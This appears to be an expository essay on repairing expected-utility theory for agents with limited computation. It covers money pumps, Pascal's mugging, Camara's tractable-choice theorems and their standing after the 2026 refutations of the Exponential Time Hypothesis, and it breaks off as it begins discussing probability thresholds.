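# Tractable amendments to expected-utility theory for agents with limited computation

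## Expected utility and the two demands on a repair

Expected-utility theory is an account of how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a machine, should choose when the results are uncertain. For each option, the agent lists the possible outcomes and gives each one a probability and a utility (a number for how much it wants that outcome). The option's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its utility. According to the theory, the agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility.

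The expected-utility rule dates from the eighteenth century and now underlies much of economics, statistics and the design of artificial agents. It has two long-standing problems. First, real agents often cannot work out which option has the highest expected utility. Second, when utilities have no upper limit, a tiny chance of an enormous prize can outweigh everything else the agent cares about. Theorists have proposed many repairs. Some are amendments, meaning changes that leave the rule's advice the same in ordinary decisions, and others replace the rule.

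### How the rule works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the sum with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but encumbered has a utility of 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella brings 5 whatever the weather, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it at home brings 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The walker should take it. In general, for an act A,

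EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of o, and P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A.

If the three utilities change to 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order. But taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker leaves it at home. The agent therefore needs to know how far apart the outcomes are in utility, as well as their order.

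Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, measured those distances with lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This person chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is adjusted until they have no preference. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

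### The axioms and the theorem

The holiday example takes for granted that people should value a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did without that assumption. In 1944 they started from four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences between lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
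- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers.

Continuity looks wrong to many people at first, because it implies that a small enough risk of death is worth taking for ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing could kill them. Independence has drawn more criticism. Many people violate it in a case that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, and their choices do not seem foolish. That case partly motivated the theories that weight outcomes by rank.

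Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Mathematicians call this kind of result a representation theorem.

The theorem derives utilities from preferences, so it gives no separate reason to multiply desires by probabilities; an agent whose preferences are orderly in these four ways already behaves as though it were doing so. The theorem does not show that a rational agent must have such preferences, a further claim that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Rationality Condition. Nor does it establish the Reality Condition, which says that an agent who can be described as maximising expected utility really has those utilities and degrees of belief. Critics point out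 that the same preferences also fit other descriptions, including one in which the agent's beliefs break the laws of probability and it does not maximise expected utility.

The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage removed that limit in 1954 by deriving probabilities as well as utilities from preferences, but he had to suppose that agents have preferences over some odd acts, such as one that yields a wet stroll whether or not it rains. Both theorems prove that a utility function exists, but neither gives a method for finding the option that maximises its expectation, and finding it may take longer than the agent has.

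An older defence of the rule appeals to the long run. By the laws of large numbers, someone who takes the same gamble many times, with independent results, will almost certainly average a gain close to the gamble's expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three weaknesses in this argument: people choose a career or a spouse only once or a few times, the results of repeated choices often depend on each other, and an almost certain result can still fail to occur. For gambles with tiny probabilities, the first weakness is the most serious, because the average gain from a one-in-a-quadrillion prize settles only after quadrillions of trials, far more than anyone gets.

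### Money pumps

If the theorem cannot show that the axioms bind, another argument is needed. The usual one is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that together leave it worse off for certain. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a job candidate in 1955 who holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more, prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that because it is more prestigious for slightly less money, and prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same sort of reason. A corrupt dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps the candidate holds the original offer again and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

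A candidate who foresees all three swaps can escape the money pump by refusing the first. Gustafsson accepts this objection to the simple version, and holds that a good money-pump argument must assume the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance. He then builds other versions that work even against agents who look ahead. He defends Completeness first, then uses it to defend Transitivity, and uses both to defend Independence. For Continuity he finds only an argument that is almost a money pump. An agent that violates this axiom may pay a fixed sum to remove a risk, however small, which is peculiar, but the agent does get rid of the risk in return.

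Critics have challenged Completeness because the other steps depend on the first. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, observes that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not address exploitation, and that money-pump arguments, which do, rest on assumptions that one can reject. In Thornley's example, an agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg. An agent that was indifferent between the two would prefer the egg once the dollar was added. Thornley calls the first case a preferential gap, which Completeness forbids.

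In the pump against such an agent, the agent starts with A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A-minus, a slightly worse version of A. It has a gap between B and each of the other two options, so it may make both swaps and end with A-minus when it could have kept A. But its preferences don't require it to make both. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. If its strict preferences are transitive, and it knows the offers and can reason backwards from the last one, this policy protects it from every pump of this type and never requires it to act against a preference.

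Gustafsson holds that what it is rational to do at a given moment depends only on the choices still ahead, so he can reply that options already refused should not count. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think that arguments like Thornley's count strongly against that principle. They seem right, because an agent that remembers what it passed up and takes care not to end with something worse is hardly confused. In any case, many decision theorists don't require Completeness. They require only that an agent could fill in the gaps in its preferences without breaking the other axioms.

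This only partly helps someone who wants to amend expected utility. The agent gives up nothing by following Thornley's policy because its preferences have gaps, pairs of options it does not rank. Several of the best-known repairs rank every pair and break Independence or Continuity instead. Defenders of such rules usually turn to resolute choice, which means settling on a plan at the start and sticking to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the natural worry that an agent that carries out a plan against its present preferences is hard to make sense of, because preferences are supposed to guide choice. Rules that ignore very small probabilities face a money pump of their own.

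Another, more practical reply is that coherence may take more effort than it is worth. A money pump needs an operator who knows the agent's preferences, has the goods to trade, and has no easier way to get the money, such as lying. That risk is modest, and avoiding it takes the work of keeping every preference consistent with every other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who ask whether advanced AI systems will or should maximise expected utility, conclude that an agent with limited resources does not always do best by complying with the axioms. So a rule is not irrational just because it departs from them, but whoever proposes it still needs to explain which axiom it drops and what an agent loses without that axiom.

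### Two reasons to want a repair

The computational problem is the easier of the two to see. The walker compares only two acts across two kinds of weather, but when an agent faces several yes-or-no choices whose results affect one another, each added choice doubles the number of combinations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no tractable procedure keeps an agent's choices consistent with the axioms.

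The other problem is with the theory's advice, and would remain even with unlimited computation. Nicolaus Bernoulli described it in a letter of 1713. In the now-standard version, the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the player wins 2^n dollars. The player has a 1/2 chance of winning $2, a 1/4 chance of winning $4, a 1/8 chance of winning $8, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected value, and there are infinitely many possible results, so the expected value is infinite. A player who maximizes expected money should therefore pay any price to play, but the game pays $4 or less three-quarters of the time. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the philosopher Ian Hacking guessed that few people would pay even $25. Someone who did would have a 15/16 chance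 of losing money.

The first repair was to measure prizes by their worth to the player instead of their amount in money. Gabriel Cramér suggested in 1728 that the worth of a sum might grow only as its square root, which reduces the value of his version of the game, with prizes starting at one coin, to about 2.9 coins. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, proposed the logarithm ten years later. Both proposals reflect a principle still in use, that each extra dollar matters less to a richer person. But neither solves the problem, because one can enlarge the prizes enough to offset the declining worth of money. If the player wins 2^n units of utility, whatever those consist of, the expected utility is infinite again.

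Richard Jeffrey objected that anybody who offers the game is a liar, since no bank could cover the prizes. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson reply, according to the current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that if the agent gives any probability above zero to the offer being genuine, its expected utility is still infinite. Every option that leaves open some chance of playing then has infinite expected utility too, so the rule cannot rank one such option above another.

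Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007, needs no infinite sums. In a dialogue that Nick Bostrom published in 2009, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back double the money tomorrow. Pascal doubts it. The mugger argues that if there is a one in a thousand chance he is honest, promising a two-thousandfold return makes the deal worthwhile. Pascal replies that a return that large is even less likely. The mugger keeps naming larger rewards, and Pascal hands over the wallet when the offer reaches a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life.

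If Pascal's confidence should fall at least as fast as the promised reward rises, the mugger can never promise enough to persuade him. But a few more words can multiply the reward by a trillion, and it is hard to see why they must always divide the probability by a trillion too. If utility is unbounded and the probability falls more slowly than the reward grows, some promise will be large enough to persuade Pascal. The same reasoning applies to an agent that meets no mugger and only thinks of unlikely ways its next act might do immense good.

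### Tractable and justified

One demand on a repair is that it be tractable. A rule is tractable if an agent can compute its choice in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. If a procedure takes n³ steps for n choices, doubling the number of choices multiplies the work by eight, and fifty choices take 125,000 steps. If it takes 2^n steps, adding a single choice doubles the work, and fifty choices take about 10^15 steps. Polynomial time is a generous standard, since a procedure that takes n^20 steps would meet it but be too slow for all but very small problems. The standard excludes procedures whose running time grows faster than any polynomial, and faster hardware does little to help with those.

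A rule is philosophically justified if there is a reason to accept it other than that it avoids the awkward case. The rule "maximise expected utility, unless a stranger promises more than 10^17 units" deals with most muggers and is quick to apply. But the only reason to adopt it is to escape them, and there is no reason to choose 10^17 over 10^16 or 10^30. A justifying reason could persuade someone who had never heard of Pascal's mugging. It might be a principle of choice that is plausible in its own right, or a fact about the agent, such as how often it makes mistakes. Fit with intuition also counts, since a rule that gives absurd advice in clear cases loses support however elegant its axioms.

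A rule of choice can meet either demand without meeting the other. Flipping a coin is tractable, but there is no good reason to choose that way. Maximizing expected utility can be impossible for anyone to carry out, even though it is as well founded as any rule of choice.

### Three test decisions

Three invented cases make the proposals easier to compare. The stakes in each are given in units of utility or convert to utility by a known formula, so the problems they raise can't be resolved by appealing to the diminishing marginal utility of money.

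In the long-shot offer, the agent can give up 1 unit of utility for a 10^-16 chance of 10^18 units. The prize contributes 10^-16 × 10^18 = 100 units of expected utility, so the offer has a net value of +99. Expected-utility theory therefore says the agent should accept, and accept again whenever the offer is repeated, though most people would refuse. An agent that accepted a billion times would give up a billion units and have about a one in ten million chance of ever winning. The case is a version of Pascal's mugging with no mugger and with fixed numbers, so the agent cannot justify refusing by arguing that the probability is really lower.

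The repeated hazard is a shortcut, such as skipping a safety check, that gains 1 unit but carries a 10^-11 chance of losing 10^12. The expected loss is 10 units, so each use has an expected value of −9 and the agent should not take the shortcut. Someone who took it a hundred times a day for eighty years would have about one chance in 34,000 of ever suffering the loss, and might well think the risk too small to consider. But the shortcut comes up 10^12 times a day across a fleet of machines that all run the same rule. If they take it, the fleet suffers about ten losses a day and ends an average day 9 × 10^12 units down. A day without any loss would occur roughly once in sixty years. With this many repetitions, the long-run argument for expected utility applies, and maximizing expected utility is plainly right. Any repair that leads an agent to disregard the long-shot offer must still lead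 it to take this hazard into account.

The linked contracts test computation instead. An agent must accept or reject each of 50 contracts, and its utility is the logarithm of its total wealth when all of them have paid out. Because of the logarithm, the worth of one contract depends on which others the agent holds. Take an agent with wealth 100 and just two contracts, both of which depend on the same fair coin. The first gains 60 on heads and loses 50 on tails. The second loses 40 on heads and gains 50 on tails. With equal chances, comparing expected logarithms comes to the same as multiplying the two possible levels of wealth and seeing which product is larger:

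| Contracts accepted | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| First only | 160 | 50 | 8,000 |
| Second only | 60 | 150 | 9,000 |
| Both | 120 | 100 | 12,000 |

An agent that judged each contract alone would reject both, even though accepting both is the best choice. If its utility were equal to its wealth, it could judge them one at a time, since each adds 5 to its wealth on average whatever happens to the other.

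With 50 contracts there are 2^50 combinations, about 10^15. Under expected-utility theory, the agent should choose the best one, and the sure way to find it is to evaluate them all. A computer checking a billion combinations a second would take 13 days for 50 contracts and about 40 trillion years for 100.

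## Making each choice separately: what polynomial time allows

With some utility functions, an agent facing many choices like the linked contracts can find the best combination without evaluating every combination. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, tried to identify these functions and found that an agent can maximise expected utility in polynomial time only if most of its choices have no bearing on one another.

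The linked contracts closely resemble the main example in an earlier draft, *High-Dimensional Decision Theory* (Camara 2020). In that example, an insurance company must accept or reject a contract from each of n clients, and its utility is the logarithm of its total funds.

### Choosing as a computation

In Camara's model, an agent faces n decisions at once, such as one for each product in a grocery shop or each asset in a portfolio. For each decision, it picks one lottery from a short menu. There is no budget, so picking a lottery in one decision never rules out a lottery in another. The outcome is a list of n numbers, one for each decision, and the agent's utility depends on the whole list. Several lotteries may depend on the same event, as the two contracts in the first section depended on the same coin toss.

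The agent is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which can run any algorithm. It reads a description of the menus and outputs its choices. If each of the n matters offers k lotteries, and each lottery has a payment for each of m possible events, the description has about n × m × k entries, and there are k^n combinations of choices. With 50 contracts, two options each and ten events, there are 1,000 entries and about 10^15 combinations. A tractable method's running time must be polynomial in the number of entries.

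Camara calls a way of choosing rational if it maximises expected utility for some continuous utility function. The function need not reflect what the agent cares about. So when Camara proves that no rational and tractable way of choosing achieves something, the result holds for every continuous utility function.

Tractability limits how an agent chooses across all possible menus, but not what it chooses from any single one. A machine could store the best answer for one particular set of 50 contracts and print it whenever that set came up. The theorems therefore concern how fast the work grows as menus get larger, and do not rule out an optimal choice from any given 50 contracts.

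A weaker requirement is that some machine could make the choices given unlimited time. Economists call this computability, and Camara cites Richter and Wong's 1999 work on it. The linked contracts meet this requirement because a machine can try every combination.

### Symmetric utility and separate choices

An investor who cares how much income arrives, but not which asset it comes from, has a symmetric utility function: swapping the payments from two assets changes nothing. Camara's Theorem 1 covers agents of this kind. If P ≠ NP, such an agent can maximise expected utility in polynomial time only if its utility function is additively separable, meaning that

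u(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ).

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. In a 2018 poll that Camara cites, 88% of theoretical computer scientists believed that some problems in NP are not in P. Nobody has proved this, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by a person or a machine.

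When utility is additively separable, the expected utility of a combination is the sum of the expected utilities of its parts. The agent can then choose the best option in each decision without considering the others, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. With two options for each of fifty contracts, this takes 100 evaluations. People often choose this way in experiments. Rabin and Weizsäcker found in 2009 that many of their subjects bracketed narrowly and ended up with combinations that were worse than other available ones, whatever the subjects' attitude to risk.

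The theorem has an odd consequence for an agent that cares only about its total wealth. Suppose its utility is f(a + b) when two contracts pay a and b. If utility is separable, this must equal g(a) + h(b) for some functions g and h. The worth of receiving b on top of a is then

f(a + b) − f(a) = h(b) − h(0),

and a has dropped out. An extra 50 is worth as much to an agent with 1,000 as to an agent with 100. The only continuous functions with this property are straight lines, so the agent must be risk-neutral, which means that it values a gamble on money at the average payment. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth is not risk-neutral, so if P ≠ NP it has no polynomial-time method that always finds its best set of contracts.

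Camara proves the theorem by showing that an agent that could always find its best combination could also solve MAX 2-SAT, a problem known to be hard. MAX 2-SAT gives a list of clauses, each about two variables, such as "v₁ is true or v₂ is false", and asks for the largest number of clauses that can hold at once. Garey, Johnson and Stockmeyer showed in 1976 that no algorithm solves MAX 2-SAT in polynomial time unless P = NP.

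The translation is simplest for an agent that can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils, so that its utility is the largest of the amounts it receives. Take two variables and these four clauses:

1. v₁ is true or v₂ is true.
2. v₁ is false or v₂ is true.
3. v₁ is true or v₂ is false.
4. v₁ is false or v₂ is false.

Suppose there are four equally likely events, one for each clause. For v₁, the agent chooses between an apple in events 1 and 3, whose clauses are satisfied when v₁ is true, and an apple in events 2 and 4, whose clauses are satisfied when v₁ is false. For v₂, it chooses between a banana in events 1 and 2 and a banana in events 3 and 4. The agent has something to eat only in the events whose clauses its choices satisfy, so its expected utility is the share of clauses satisfied. The maximum is 3/4, because every assignment leaves one clause unsatisfied. The same construction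 works for any number of variables and clauses, and writing out the menus takes little time, so a fast method for finding the agent's best choices would also be a fast method for MAX 2-SAT.

The payments must be chosen more carefully for other symmetric functions. Camara covers all of these functions, using either MAX 2-SAT or the problem of satisfying as few clauses as possible. The logarithm of total wealth falls under the minimization problem, because a payment is worth less to an agent that already holds another.

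The theorem also goes beyond von Neumann and Morgenstern's by showing that if the agent's choices are rational and tractable, a machine can compute its utility function efficiently. The machine adjusts the chances in a lottery until the agent's preference switches, as in the holiday example. If each choice halves the range in which the switch could lie, twenty choices determine the utility of an outcome to within one part in a million.

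### A few links between choices

Even without symmetry, an agent can choose quickly despite some links between its choices. In one of Camara's examples, a person must decide where to live and how much to buy of various products. Petrol is worth more in Los Angeles and snow boots are worth more in Chicago, but once the city is fixed, no purchase affects the value of another. The person can work out the best purchases for each city, one product at a time, and then compare the cities. With 10 cities and 1,000 products that each come in 10 quantities, this takes about 100,000 evaluations. Camara calls such methods dynamic choice bracketing.

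Camara uses a graph to define how many links are too many. Each matter is a dot, and a line joins two dots unless utility splits into two parts, one that ignores the first matter and one that ignores the second. In the example, the only lines run from the city to each product. The Hadwiger number measures how interconnected the graph is. It is the size of the largest group of dots, each joined to every other, that can be made by deleting dots and merging dots that share a line. A utility function is Hadwiger separable if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of n. For symmetric functions, the graph has either no lines or every possible line, so Hadwiger separability amounts to additive separability.

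By Theorem 2, expected utility is tractable only for Hadwiger separable functions. The theorem assumes the non-uniform Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. Theorem 3 is the converse and needs no unproved assumption. If the function is Hadwiger separable and its value for any given outcome is easy to compute, a machine can maximise its expectation in polynomial time. In both theorems the machine may use advice, a string of polynomial length that depends on the length of the menu but not on its contents. The advice could include a description of the graph.

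Theorem 3 probably claims too much. Suppose the matters form a square grid and each interacts only with its four neighbours. A grid is planar, meaning it can be drawn without crossing lines, and a planar graph of any size has a Hadwiger number of at most 4. The theorem therefore implies that this agent can choose quickly. But lotteries can switch single links on and off by paying out in only two neighbouring matters in a given event, and menus built this way can encode hard planar problems. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) lists planar 3-SAT among the problems that remain hard under a plausible assumption. Camara notes that earlier algorithms of this type needed a stricter condition based on treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. That condition would exclude large grids, because a grid's treewidth grows with its side. The other three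 theorems do not depend on Theorem 3.

### Rational, tractable, nearly optimal: pick two

Suppose an agent wants to maximise the logarithm of its wealth but cannot do so in the time it has. It could keep to the axioms by maximising a different, tractable utility function, or it could break them and look for choices that come close to the best. According to Theorem 4, for a large class of goals the agent does far better by breaking the axioms. A simple rule that breaks them guarantees half of the best expected utility, while no rational and tractable way of choosing guarantees any fixed fraction of it as the number of matters grows.

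The theorem applies to goals that are symmetric, increase with every payment, have diminishing returns, and grow more slowly than some power of n below 1. The logarithm and the square root of total wealth qualify. The theorem assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, which means that polynomial-length advice would not make the hardest problems in NP solvable in polynomial time. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, and most theorists believe it. Karp and Lipton proved in 1980 that if it were false, part of a hierarchy of complexity classes above NP would collapse.

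The menu in Camara's proof fits the linked contracts if each new contract would replace an existing one. Suppose there are 52 equally likely events and the agent has a wealth of 1 before any payment. Each of its 50 clients has an old contract that pays the agent 1 in either event 51 or event 52. The new contract for client i would instead pay 1 only in event i. Taken alone, each old contract is better than its replacement because it is twice as likely to pay. An agent that judges each client separately therefore keeps all 50 old contracts, which gives it a 1/26 chance of receiving 50 and a 25/26 chance of receiving nothing.

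The best plan keeps two old contracts and accepts new ones from the other 48 clients. It brings in some money in every event except the few that the two clients with old contracts leave uncovered. This plan raises the expected logarithm of wealth by 0.68, while keeping all the old contracts raises it by 0.15, or 22% as much. With 1,000 clients, that percentage falls to 2%.

A rational and tractable agent can judge some clients together, but its utility function can link only a limited number of them. Camara colours the graph of these links so that no two linked clients share a colour. A sparse graph needs few colours, so one colour must cover a large share of the clients. The agent judges the clients of that colour separately, and offering the harmful menu to them alone is enough to make it do badly.

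The greedy rule does much better. It takes the matters in order and picks the option in each with the highest expected utility, given its earlier picks and assuming that all later matters will pay nothing. With the 50 clients, it keeps the first two old contracts. A third old contract would raise wealth from 3 to 4 in two events, while the new one would raise it from 1 to 2 in one event. In logarithms the new contract is worth more, so the rule accepts it, and it also accepts the new contract for each of the remaining 47 clients. Here the greedy rule finds the best plan after 100 evaluations.

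The greedy rule does not always find the best plan, but it gets at least half of that plan's value when utility depends on total wealth. If the agent kept its greedy picks and also received every payment from the best plan, it would be at least as well off as under the best plan. Because of diminishing returns, each extra payment adds no more than it would have added when the greedy rule reached that choice, and the rule then picked something at least as good. The extra payments together therefore add no more than the greedy picks did, so the best plan is worth at most twice the greedy one.

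The argument assumes that payments are never negative and that receiving nothing has zero utility, so it does not directly cover contracts that can lose money. In the first section's example, where the agent has a wealth of 100 and is offered two contracts on one coin, the greedy rule rejects each contract in turn and misses the gain from holding both. To apply the guarantee, one has to measure utility from the worst case, in which the agent loses 50 on one contract and 40 on the other and has 10 left. On that scale, holding neither contract scores 2.30 and holding both scores 2.39, so the greedy rule gets 96% of the maximum. Measured from the starting wealth, it gets none of the possible gain. Because the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, a guarantee of half the maximum means little until that zero is specified.

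Still, the theorem provides a positive reason to break the axioms, which the money-pump debate lacked. The greedy rule breaks Continuity because it gives earlier matters absolute priority over later ones. Camara also builds a rule that runs the greedy rule alongside any rational and tractable method, compares the two results by the agent's true goal, and takes the better one. On every menu of the kind in the model, this combined rule does at least as well as the rational method, and on some it does far better. Its preferences seem to change from one menu to the next, so no single utility function describes them. An agent that cares about results has little reason to mind that, unless somebody can exploit it.

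### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some way of setting n variables to true or false satisfies a list of clauses, each with three variables or their negations. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Paturi conjectured that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. This conjecture is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Theorem 2 assumes the non-uniform version, which extends it to algorithms with advice.

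OpenAI refuted the hypothesis on 26 October 2026. A day later, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a separate refutation, the core of which an AI model had found without human input. The exponent in the new running times is about n log log n / √(log n), which grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. The algorithms need no advice but still work when given some, so the non-uniform hypothesis is also false. Theorem 2 therefore has a false premise.

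That leaves the theorem without a proof, but its conclusion could still be true. Fortnow makes the same point about the hypothesis's other consequences in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new algorithms still take far longer than polynomial time, so they don't affect the assumptions behind Camara's other theorems.

| Theorem | Claim | Assumption | Standing in December 2026 |
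|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Symmetric utility is tractable only if additively separable | P ≠ NP | Open, widely believed |
| 2 | Utility is tractable only if Hadwiger separable | Non-uniform Exponential Time Hypothesis | Assumption false |
| 3 | Hadwiger separable utility is tractable | None | Doubtful, because of grids |
| 4 | No rational and tractable rule guarantees a fixed fraction of the best result, but a greedy rule gets half | NP not contained in P/poly | Open, widely believed |

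Theorem 4 needs a small repair. Its published proof cites Theorem 2 to show that the graph is sparse. Another of Camara's results can replace Theorem 2 at this step, and it assumes only that NP is not contained in P/poly. It shows that the Hadwiger number of a tractable utility function must grow more slowly than any fixed power of n. This bound is looser than the logarithmic one, but still tight enough to drive the guaranteed fraction to zero.

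A slightly weaker version of Theorem 2 may also be provable. Brunner and colleagues propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. It implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any c below 1, and the new algorithms do not violate it. Brunner and colleagues show that many of the old hardness results carry over with a tiny loss in the exponent. If the hypothesis also holds for algorithms with advice, Camara's argument should show that the Hadwiger number of a tractable utility function cannot grow as fast as (log n)^1.01, compared with the original theorem's limit of log n.

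Camara's website lists the paper as under revision for the *Journal of Political Economy*. The public draft dates from November 2021 and still treats the non-uniform hypothesis as an open conjecture. Camara (2024) announced the same main results in a talk with the same title.

The refutation changes nothing for anyone who has to make actual choices. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large a problem must be before OpenAI's algorithm does anything other than try every setting. The version in the main text requires 2^(10^10) variables, and a second version, in an appendix, requires 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a problem of either size, because the observable universe has only roughly 2^266 atoms.

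Anthropic's algorithm is no more practical. Majdoddin improved it in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), but even in the most favourable case, with as many clauses as variables, the improved version beats the best earlier methods only from about 2^420 clauses. Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm built on the same plan can beat those methods on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will ever beat the solvers that engineers already use.

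### Hard menus and ordinary ones

One objection to the whole approach is that those solvers often solve large 3-SAT problems from industry quickly, although they fail on some small ones. Polynomial time, as Camara uses it, limits the time taken in the slowest case, which may never come up. Fortnow allows for this when he writes that P ≠ NP could be true while existing tools work well on the problems people care about.

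The difficulty of choosing among the linked contracts depends on the menu. Suppose all 50 contracts depend on a single coin flip, and each pays or costs a whole number of dollars up to 100. The total on heads then lies between −5,000 and 5,000. A computer can go through the contracts one by one and keep only the highest total on tails for each possible total on heads. This finds the best set exactly in about half a million steps instead of 10^15. Camara's hard menus involve many events, and each contract pays in a different set of them. An agent whose contracts all depend on a few common causes, such as interest rates or the weather, may never face such a menu.

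In *Tractable Choice*, a shorter article from 2023, Camara replies with an example. An algorithm takes one minute on 99% of menus and a year on the rest. An agent who can't wait a year can run it for a minute and, if it hasn't finished, settle for something worse. This procedure is sensible and tractable, since it always finishes in about a minute, but it isn't rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, which requires the best choice every time. Camara concludes that people who dislike worst-case analysis should ask for a looser definition of rationality rather than of tractability.

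The reply is fair, but it leaves open that an agent might maximise expected utility on nearly every menu it will ever see, with a time limit for the others. A designer could reasonably be content with that. The theorems exclude only a guarantee that covers every menu. The lack of such a guarantee matters most when someone else writes the menus, since an opponent who knows the agent's method can look for the cases it handles badly.

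Choosing separately or greedily saves computation but doesn't change how an agent treats tiny chances of huge prizes. An agent using either rule still multiplies utilities by probabilities, so it accepts the long-shot offer at its net value of +99, as an agent with unlimited time would. Both rules also give the right answer for the repeated hazard. The fleet's utility is the sum of its machines' gains and losses (it is additively separable), so each machine can decide alone without any loss. Each one refuses the shortcut, whose expected value is −9.

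## Ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold

An agent can refuse the long-shot offer by setting a probability threshold, ε, and treating every outcome less likely than ε as impossible. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who devised the St Petersburg game, suggested this solution. He wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however much they add to the expected value.

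Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, describes later versions of the suggestion to ignore small probabilities. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon put the threshold at 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, a risk reasonable people usually ignore. The mathematician Condorcet argued in a similar way for 1 in 144,768. The philosopher Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that a rational agent may ignore small enough probabilities, and Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that it should. Monton's own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, close to the chance of fifty tails in a row, though he thinks other people may reasonably choose a different one.

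### The calculation

Risk managers call a risk that is small enough to ignore *de minimis*. Another philosopher, Martin Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, sets out the usual way of building such risks into expected utility. For each option, the agent does the following:

1. It lists the possible outcomes and drops every one with a probability below ε.
2. It divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
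3. It multiplies each remaining outcome's utility by its new probability and adds up the results.

The agent then chooses the option with the highest total. In symbols, the value of an act A is

EU_ε(A) = Σ (P_A(o) / K) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the outcomes with P_A(o) ≥ ε, and K is the total probability of those outcomes.

In the St Petersburg game, the chance that the first heads comes on toss n is 1/2^n. If ε is 10^-30, the agent counts the first 99 results and drops the rest, because 2^99 is less than 10^30 and 2^100 is more. Each counted result adds $1 to the expected value, and rescaling the remaining probabilities changes the total by far less than a cent, so the game is worth about $99. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives the same figure. Under Monton's threshold the game is worth $50, under Condorcet's $17 and under Buffon's $13.

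These values are finite, but most people would still consider $99 a bad price, since a player who pays it loses money 63 times in 64. ε has to be about 1 in 34 million to bring the price down to $25, which Hacking thought few people would pay.

Suppose an agent sets ε at 10^-10 and faces the test decisions. It ignores the long-shot prize, which has a probability of 10^-16, and refuses because it counts only the 1 unit it would give up. In the repeated hazard, it ignores the loss, which has a probability of 10^-11, and takes the shortcut to gain 1 unit. If every machine in the fleet does the same, the fleet's average net loss is 9 × 10^12 units a day.

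With ε at 10^-12, the agent would give the right answer in both cases. But this depends on the numbers in those cases, and a larger fleet could have the same problem with a rarer hazard.

### Reasons to ignore small chances

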